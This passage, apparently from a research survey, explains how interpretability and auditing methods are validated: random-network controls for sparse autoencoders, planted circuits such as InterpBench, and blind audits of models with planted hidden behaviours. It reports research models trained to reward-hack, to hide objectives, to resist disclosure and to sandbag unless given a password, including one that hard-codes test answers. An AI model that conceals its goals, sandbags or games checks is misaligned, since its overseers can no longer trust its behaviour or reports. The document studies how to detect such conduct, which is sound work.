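The same problem affects the automated scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version used the model's weights from before training. The second used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third also used such weights but kept the trained embeddings.

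They added a case that ought to fail. They took a trained model and replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred, so no token had a consistent vector.

The researchers sampled 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, described each entry after reading texts that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples were the ones that activated the entry. The scores for trained and randomised models were far closer to each other than to those for the noise case. The same was broadly true of measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

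Many entries in the random models had a clear but trivial meaning. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model with random layers, one entry responded to the word "tasks" and another to the word "small". Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each entry's activation spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised models. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. This measure is preliminary, but it distinguished trained models from randomised ones when the average score could not.

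In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language model unchanged. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that randomising the autoencoder and randomising the language model challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. Each control tests whether the randomised component's training affects the score.

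An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how strongly each entry responds to an input, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each entry. Korznikov and colleagues froze one or the other at its random starting values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They report that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from single entries (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

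This result is less damning than it sounds, because the closest matches generally come from the mild version. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance and the decoder could still learn a lot.

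Full freezing did more harm, lowering explained variance from 0.85 to about 0.6 and editing scores from between 0.72 and 0.74 to roughly 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of entries had descriptions that scored above 0.7. The exception was predicting concepts from single entries, where a fully frozen decoder matched the trained one at one setting. This score deserves the least trust of the four because, as Korznikov and colleagues explain, some of the tens of thousands of entries will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

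### Whether a random network is too easy

A trained model without the target mechanism differs from a random network in almost every way. It has learned grammar and facts, and it contains many mechanisms that may resemble the target. A probe for hidden objectives might flag no random networks simply because their activations look nothing like the ones it was built for, but then flag honest models that are discussing secrets.

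Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they try a diagnostic test on healthy volunteers instead of patients who have a different illness with similar symptoms. A test's accuracy can change with the mix of easy and hard cases, which is called a spectrum effect. Suppose a probe raises no alarms on 100 random networks but 12 alarms on 40 honest trained models. Its specificity is 100 per cent on the random networks and 70 per cent on the trained models, and only the 70 per cent figure is relevant to someone who wants to use it on trained models.

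The objection is a good reason not to read much into a pass, but a failure still counts against the method. If a method reports the same learned mechanism in a random network, researchers don't need a harder control to know that something is wrong. The formal test has a similar asymmetry. Almost anything that training changes, including the size of the activations, could produce a significant difference from random networks, so rejecting the idea that a finding comes from random computation is only weak evidence for a particular explanation of it.

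Researchers can make the control network more realistic in steps. An easy first step is to use random weights whose sizes match those of the trained model. Heap and colleagues found that such networks resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained network did. Next come random layers on trained embeddings, then early checkpoints, and finally fully trained models that lack only the target condition, such as the clean language models discussed in a later section. As the controls become more realistic, researchers can be less certain that they lack the mechanism. A late checkpoint, unlike a random network, might already have a learned objective.

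### Positive controls

A method that never finds anything passes every negative control, with a specificity of 100 per cent and a sensitivity of zero. Researchers who raise a method's detection threshold until it stops finding mechanisms in random networks may also make it miss real ones. They can discover this only with positive controls, which are networks known to contain the mechanism.

Korznikov and colleagues ran such a check on artificial activations, which they built by combining 3,200 known directions. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of entries and the correct average number of active ones. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real models, four autoencoder designs all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered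 directions were common ones. This would be a serious weakness for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model deceives someone.

Interpreting a negative result also requires positive controls. For example, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether directions involved in refusing requests in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, lie within a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from the model's activations on moral content. The score is 1 if a direction lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it lies entirely outside.

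At the token just before the model's reply, held-out directions known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47. Reblitz-Richardson also scored random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations, and their 95th percentile was 0.557. The test therefore failed to distinguish the moral directions it was meant to detect from random ones, so a low score for refusal at this token could not show that refusal was unrelated to the moral directions.

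This happened because activations at this token varied in few directions. By one common estimate, the effective number was 14.7, compared with more than 40 at tokens in the request. In a space of 14.7 equal dimensions, a random direction has on average 3/14.7 of its squared length inside any three-dimensional subspace. The square root of this is 0.45, so the moral directions scored about as high as random directions would.

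The random reference can fail too. In Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, a single dimension accounted for 59 per cent of the variance. Random directions drawn to match this pattern nearly all pointed the same way, and their 95th percentile reached 0.92, which left almost no room for a real effect to exceed it. The main remedy was to rescale every dimension to the same variance before drawing the random directions.

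Random directions are also a useful negative control for steering. In an earlier experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along a "harm" direction flipped 23 per cent of replies between refusing and complying. Reblitz-Richardson later steered the same model along the harm direction and 20 random directions of matched length. This time the harm direction flipped no replies. The random directions flipped many of the replies that were already close to the boundary, with a 95th-percentile flip rate of 61 per cent at the lower strength and 83 per cent at the higher one. The number of flipped replies was therefore not evidence that the harm direction had any special role.

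All of these examples come from one research programme that studied four models and demonstrated each kind of failure on only one or two of them. The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### Simple baselines

A method that reports no mechanism in random networks and finds what it should in positive controls may still be no better than a much simpler method. Comparing it with a simple baseline is a third kind of control, which tests the method's usefulness more than its specificity.

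*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of building probes for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. One used a small number of sparse autoencoder entries, and the other applied five standard methods, such as logistic regression, directly to the model's activations. If the entries correspond to concepts, they should help most when data are scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled. The team tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

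To avoid selecting methods with hindsight, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered average performance. Including them brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. With noisy labels, which make validation data unreliable, the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

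The strength of the baseline made a large difference. Autoencoder probes beat the baselines only 2.2 per cent of the time when both used the last token of each text. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes could combine information from all the tokens but the baseline still used only the last one, and fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could combine tokens too. The autoencoder's apparent advantage in the second comparison therefore came largely from using more of the text.

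Other researchers have reported that autoencoder classifiers beat baselines that use only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that no one can attribute this to a weak baseline unless the studies also match in their models, data and choice of features.

Average performance can also hide an advantage on some examples. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one autoencoder entry often disagreed with the labels, and that the labels were often wrong. Logistic regression revealed the same labelling errors, but the single entry was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

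## Testing on small networks with a planted circuit

Unlike an autoencoder, a method that searches for circuits needs a whole network with a known circuit as its positive control. Researchers have often used circuits worked out by hand, such as the one in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task, in which the model must name the person who receives something. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested this circuit by patching each component in turn and counting how often the answer changed. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first layer's multilayer perceptron changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time, but the published circuit omits it because the original study didn't examine it. Anyone using that circuit as an answer key would count this component as a false positive.

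Researchers can avoid this problem by building the circuit themselves. They can write the network's weights directly, or train a network until its internals follow a program they have chosen.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), writes a transformer's weights directly from a short program. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each token separately, as a multilayer perceptron does. The other selects some tokens and averages their values, as an attention head does.

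One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the sequence x, a, c, x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations leading from the input to the output.
2. It lists every value that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the sequence length are fixed.
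3. It translates each operation into a multilayer perceptron or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each value exists before a later part needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the activation vector, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled network for this example has 14 numbers in its activation vector at each token. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark for x, and one holds the answer. One perceptron and one attention head perform the whole computation, so the circuit is known with certainty.

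However, compiled networks are a poor test bed because they differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and the networks have no superposition, which is the overlapping storage of more features than there are dimensions. A method that returned every component with non-zero weights would do very well on a Tracr network but would be useless on a trained one, where almost every weight is non-zero. Lindner and colleagues themselves recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, but add that a useful method might even fail on them if it relies on some property that only trained models have.

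Training a compression matrix to squeeze the activations into fewer dimensions was meant to make the networks more realistic. The x-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The original network used a separate dimension for each position that a token could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. It gave the right answers in a different way, so the original program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

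### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training starts from an ordinary trainable network and pushes its internals towards a chosen program. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, developed it to help networks generalise, but it also produces test cases. Researchers first decide which part of the network should hold each variable V of the program. They then take two inputs, a base b and a source s, and run both the program and the network on b, with V set to the value it has on s. The training loss is

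For each pair of inputs b and s, the program runs on b with V set to the value it has on s, and the network runs on b with the activations assigned to V set to the values they have on s. L(interchange) is the sum, over pairs, of the error between the two outputs.

If this loss is zero for every variable and every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen mapping.

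A tiny network shows why training on correct answers isn't enough. Its task is to output "true" only if both of its inputs are true, which count as 1 (false counts as 0). In the program, one variable holds the first input and another holds the second. The network has two hidden units:

- unit 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- unit 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network answers "true" if its units add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. On the base input (false, true), unit 2 is 0.5. An interchange intervention then sets unit 1 to 0.45, its value on the source input (true, false). After the same swap, the program has two true variables and outputs "true", but the network's units add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". Because each unit depends slightly on the wrong input, 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer,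 for an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent. A single training update on this loss raised the accuracy to 100 per cent.

This loss has a gap, because training only swaps the parts of the network that researchers have assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes. Suppose that node does so, the other two compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. The extra nodes cancel out, so the output is always correct, both normally and after a swap of the first node. But if the base input is x = 1 and researchers take only the second node's value from x = 5, the output changes from 5 to 9. The two extra nodes are supposed to be outside the circuit, yet they affect the output, and the training never penalises this.

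Strict interchange intervention training closes the gap with a second loss:

For each pair of inputs b and s, the network runs on b with a component outside the circuit set to the value it takes on s. L(strict) is the sum, over these pairs, of the error between the network's output and the correct output for b.

The strict loss penalizes the network if swapping a component outside the circuit changes the answer. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained networks with and without the strict loss. Without it, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output, even though the networks passed every test on the components inside the circuit.

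### InterpBench and its checks

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with the strict method. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs for tasks such as spotting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens, and the other follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr models, and the team also checked the indirect-object model. They gave the networks up to four attention heads per layer, more than the programs needed, so that a search method could wrongly select heads outside the circuit.

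Each of the 16 models was trained until it passed every swap test, inside and outside the circuit, on separate validation inputs. Each component was then tested to see how often swapping it changed the output. The rate was zero for almost all components outside the circuit, and the highest in any model was 9 per cent. Components inside the circuit usually had large effects, but one component in a model that copies its input had none. A method that left this component out would score lower on sensitivity, even though leaving it out seems sensible.

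Setting activations to zero gave less clear results than swapping them. In one model, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the strict loss allows a component to add the same constant on every input. Swapping activations between inputs leaves that constant unchanged, but zeroing removes it. Most of the outside components with large effects varied very little across inputs, which fits this explanation, but a few varied more, and their effects remain unexplained. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

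To judge realism, InterpBench trained similar networks on the same tasks in the ordinary way. On one task, it compared the networks' weight distributions using a measure of divergence that is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the Tracr network. InterpBench also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network at many thresholds, removed what ACDC rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the results for ordinary networks was 0.80 for strictly trained networks and 0.57 for Tracr networks. InterpBench's networks are clearly more realistic than Tracr's. But the ordinary networks were also tiny and did only one task each, so the comparison doesn't show how closely InterpBench's networks resemble a language model.

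### Scoring a method connection by connection

Because the planted circuit is known, researchers can fill in the two-by-two table for each network. In a made-up example, a network has 200 candidate connections, 10 of which belong to the planted circuit. A method returns 12 connections, of which 8 are correct.

| | In the planted circuit | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Returned** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
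| **Left out** | 2 | 186 | 188 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 8 of 10, or 80 per cent, and the specificity is 186 of 190, or 97.9 per cent. The positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is 8 of 12, or 67 per cent.

A third of the returned circuit is wrong, but the specificity is close to perfect, for the same reason as in the earlier GPT-2 small example. The rarer the true connections, the more misleading high specificity becomes. On a network with 2,000 candidates and 10 true connections, a method with the same sensitivity and specificity would return 8 correct connections and about 42 wrong ones, a precision of only 16 per cent.

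Most search methods rank the connections, and the researcher decides how many to keep. Benchmarks therefore often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average. The AUROC is useful for comparing rankings, but it depends only on sensitivity and specificity across all cut-offs, so it can be high even when precision is poor. Someone who plans to use the circuit needs to know its precision at the size they will use.

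### Which methods find the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues calculated the AUROC of five methods on each of the 16 main models. ACDC tests connections one at a time by patching. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients at several points between two inputs, which is slower but more accurate. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off without harming performance, and has one version for components and another for connections.

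The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
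| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand rather than planted ones, had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is significantly better than the connection version, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The effect is tiny, and a standard correction for comparing ten pairs of methods would require a p-value below 0.005. It seems safer to say that ACDC, EAP-IG and the connection version of subnetwork probing were about equally good.

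EAP may have come last partly because of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found that the gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained each one until it passed every swap test. Small gradients would handicap EAP, which relies on gradients at a single point.

EAP did much better on a later benchmark, *MIB*, for which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one new network with a planted indirect-object circuit. One version of EAP-IG had the best AUROC, 0.81, while another scored 0.71. Plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on what it used to replace activations. They did not test ACDC.

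The most surprising score was 0.28 for exact patching, which measures each connection's effect directly instead of estimating it. A score this low means that it usually ranked true connections below false ones. But on the same task in GPT-2 small, whose true circuit is unknown, the circuits it found matched the full model's performance better than any other method's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when several may matter together. Results from a single network also seem rather noisy, since random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

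In 2026, Geng and colleagues tested four methods on ten of InterpBench's newer models. They made each method return a circuit the same size as the planted one, then measured how often that circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new inputs. This test compares behaviour, so it doesn't measure how many of the circuit's connections were correct.

| Method | Gupta and colleagues, 16 networks: AUROC | Mueller and colleagues, one network: AUROC | Geng and colleagues, ten networks: agreement with the full network |
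|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Among the best | 0.71 and 0.81 | 99.7 to 100% |
| ACDC | Among the best | Not tested | 96.6 to 99.4% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | Among the best | Not tested | 93.9 to nearly 100% |
| EAP | Worst | 0.73 to 0.78 | 25.8 to 99.7% |

EAP-IG has the most consistent record, with the highest average agreement on all ten of the newer networks. EAP did about as well as the others on most of the ten but failed badly on two. However, on every task, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full network at least as often as the planted circuits did, so a researcher who didn't know the planted circuits would have had no reason to prefer them. On one task, EAP-IG's circuit agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent for the planted circuit.

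Geng and colleagues also used the planted circuits to test faithfulness scores. They swapped some of a circuit's connections for the same number of wrong ones and compared the altered circuit with the original. When they replaced the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the circuit with worse behaviour scored as more faithful in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons on any task. With zeros instead, this rose to 77.2 per cent on the worst task. Researchers who must rely on faithfulness for a natural model should therefore avoid replacing these signals with zeros.

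Tests on planted circuits have produced less evidence about features, the individual concepts that a network represents. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features for the results to mean much. MIB has a second set of tests for methods that locate a variable inside a network, but these use ordinary language models and a guess at the algorithm. One test looks for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The best method matched the predicted outputs in at most 44 per cent of swaps in Gemma-2 and 65 per cent in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues note that these models may not have a carry variable. A low score would count against the method if the variable had been planted, but here the guess at the algorithm could be wrong instead.

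### How the answer key can be wrong

All these scores assume that the network uses the planted circuit. This assumption can fail in several ways, most of which are detectable.

The network may follow the program only on inputs like those used in training. The strict loss trains components outside the circuit not to affect the answer on those inputs, but they may still affect it on others. InterpBench's standard checks can't detect this, because researchers sampled the validation inputs for the same tasks and in the same way as the training inputs. To test for it, they would have to repeat the swaps on different inputs, such as unusual combinations of tokens, and see whether components outside the circuit change the answer.

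The network may also learn redundant routes. If training disturbs only one outside component at a time, another can learn to take over. Each component then looks unimportant when researchers test it alone, and the problem appears only when they disturb several together. The 16 main models show signs of this. Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation. If those components were constant, this should have changed nothing, but accuracy on the 14 classification tasks fell to between 63 and 100 per cent. They caution that replacing so much at once can push a network into an unnatural state. For the 69 models they added later, they changed the strict loss so that each outside component had a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, with all the chosen ones swapped together. The published ranking of methods comes from the older models.

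The mapping from program to network may be too coarse to support the score. InterpBench assigns variables to whole attention heads, while the search methods separately test the parts of a head that determine where it attends and what it copies. Gupta and colleagues therefore give a method credit for the whole head if it finds any part. In their indirect-object model, each step of the program maps to an entire layer of four heads, so the answer key doesn't identify which head performs the step.

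Coarse mapping can also leave connections off the list. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the connections listed in InterpBench could remove contributions that the planted circuit needed, so they kept every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit. A method that found one of the unlisted connections could be penalized for it. The simplest check is to run the circuit with only the listed connections. If it can't reproduce the network's answers, the list is incomplete.

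Finally, researchers can tune a method to the benchmark. InterpBench publishes its planted circuits, and its models share quirks such as very small gradients, so someone could choose settings that work only on these networks. Such a method would score lower on networks in which other people planted circuits after the settings were fixed. MIB keeps a private test set to guard against similar tuning.

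The same can happen with faithfulness scores. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove connections from a network and rewards it for the faithfulness of the circuit that remains. The agent finds faithful circuits for behaviours it was not trained on, which saves a lot of searching. But given the errors that Geng and colleagues found, it might also learn to produce circuits that score well for the wrong reasons. Planted circuits can test this directly. If faithfulness rises during training while precision on the planted connections stays flat or falls, the agent is learning to raise its score without getting better at finding the circuit.

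## Testing on language models with a planted hidden behaviour

A planted circuit can show whether a method finds the right components, but auditors usually ask questions about a whole language model, such as whether it secretly favours one country. Researchers can test methods on such questions by training a model to behave in an unwanted way and asking an investigator to discover the behaviour, with each model serving as one test case.

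Researchers know less about these models than about networks with a planted circuit. They know which behaviour they trained into the model and can measure how often it appears, but they did not specify the mechanism that produces it. A test on such a model can therefore show that a method helps an investigator name the right behaviour, but not that it identifies the right components.

### The first blind audit

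Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed this kind of test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score that training rewards), then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

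All four teams examined the same model, so this result provides only one case for a claim about models and does not amount to a sensitivity of 75 per cent. The exercise also included no clean models, so the teams had no opportunity to raise a false alarm about one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later included clean models in its own version of the exercise.

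People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes replacing human auditors with a language model that can chat with the audited model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. This agent found the hidden objective from the original exercise in 13 per cent of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because the developers had used the audited model while building the agent.

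### AuditBench's models and investigator

AuditBench extends the exercise to 56 models. All start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

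Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For one version, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other, they used 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the model then behaved as the documents described.

At this stage, many models admitted to the behaviour. According to an earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents admitted to it on about 51 per cent of test prompts, compared with about 9 per cent for models trained on conversations. The team therefore collected admissions, rewrote them to remove anything revealing, and used them to train the models against disclosure. The weaker form of this training, supervised fine-tuning, used the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. The stronger form, KTO, also used the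 original admissions as examples to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against disclosure gives 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool:

- Three tools changed how the target produced text. Prefilling supplied the first words of its reply, user sampling had it write the user's message, and text completion had it continue a passage with no chat format.
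- Three more tools automated these techniques by having another model write up to 100 prompts at a time.
- One tool gave the investigator results from Petri, an existing agent that holds long test conversations.
- Five tools used the target's internals. They were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words.

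After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The study used 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

### Success by tool and by type of training

| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
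| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without automation | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Their advantage depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and in 82.6 per cent with the stronger. Its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on conversation-trained models. Continuing raw text closely resembles the training that the document-trained models received, so the tool may partly be recovering text from training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that interpretability results depend strongly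 on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

Tools that used the model's internals helped on only one of the four types of model. On document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, the success rate was about 34 per cent with or without them. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Nearly every tool did worst on the conversation-trained models with the stronger training. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on these models than chat alone, so an auditor might gain little by combining them.

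These averages hide some large gains. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it also discovered this in 15 runs with each of two of the automated prompting tools.

This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools. All 12 had the weaker training against disclosure, which may partly explain why the internal tools did worse on models with the stronger kind. Tuning can't explain the whole pattern, though, because six of the 12 were conversation-trained, and the tools brought no clear gain on that group.

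### Why good evidence may not help an investigator

A tool can produce useful evidence without improving the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed the gap by also testing each tool without the investigator. In one such test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's outputs would have pointed a newcomer towards it. Comparing the results with and without the investigator suggested three causes of the gap.

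Investigators sometimes underused a tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. The automated version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs.

Misleading output also drew investigators away from approaches that worked. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Petri's standard test conversations mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resemble sabotage. Investigators that read Petri's summaries probed the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used the probes to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

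In other runs, the investigator saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder returned closely related entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the planted behaviour can easily recognise such a clue, while an investigator has to choose among a huge number of possible explanations.

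An evaluator should therefore treat the tool and its user together as the index test. If either changes, the error rates may change too. AuditBench's results don't show that the autoencoder is useless, because a more capable investigator might make much better use of it. But a high score from a judge who knows the answer is weak evidence of how well an auditor would do.

### Reading the success rates as sensitivity

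Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the share of runs in which the investigator finds it resembles a test's sensitivity. Success is harder than in an ordinary test, though, because the investigator must name the behaviour, not just say that something is wrong.

Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, because each guess is another chance to be right. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71 per cent of the time, more often than the investigator did with any tool. The investigator did not have the list, so it would rarely succeed by luck. If every run with the best tool ended in ten guesses, and at most one guess per run was right, then fewer than 6 in 100 guesses named the planted behaviour. An auditor who had to act on each guess would want to know this figure as well as the success rate. Some of the other guesses may still have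 been true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove odd behaviours that Llama already had.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) has a similar source of inflation. It evaluates activation oracles at two layers and the logit lens at three, then keeps each tool's highest score. An auditor who didn't already know the planted behaviour could not tell which layer would score best.

The investigator in AuditBench was also told that the developers had deliberately inserted a misaligned behaviour, and later messages repeated this. They encouraged it to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supported that many. It would probably still return a list of suspicions if given the same instructions and a model with no planted behaviour. If any suspicion counted as a positive result, specificity could be close to zero.

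AuditBench can't show whether this is so, because the investigator never audited a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues used the original Llama as a baseline for other checks, such as whether training had strengthened each behaviour. The design is reasonable for comparing tools, since the investigator had the same instructions with each one, but it doesn't give a false positive rate. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how often an alarm would be correct.

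The success rates also assume that each behaviour is really present. If a model failed to learn its behaviour, an investigator who finds nothing is right but is scored as having missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for this in 50 scenarios per model, and every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, selected seven models from a second set, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model. They used preregistered criteria to select models according to how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen.

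### Clean models as controls

Taylor and colleagues included clean models in an exercise on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared three clean models and two that deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Another team had to identify the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompting and deception probes in the first phase, and further training of the models in the second.

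In the first phase, the investigators caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the sandbagger they had missed. One of the benign models was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators gave it a 95 per cent chance of sandbagging, although they had the original, which they knew was benign, for comparison. The rules did not let them try to work out which model each one came from.

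The other two benign models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. These habits made transcripts look suspicious, and the double negatives also triggered the deception probes. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the result, so people, too, can have correct evidence and not use it.

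In the second phase, they trained some of the models on a single correct answer to a test question. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they became less confident that the other one was sandbagging. Later analysis showed that this training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some benign models, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

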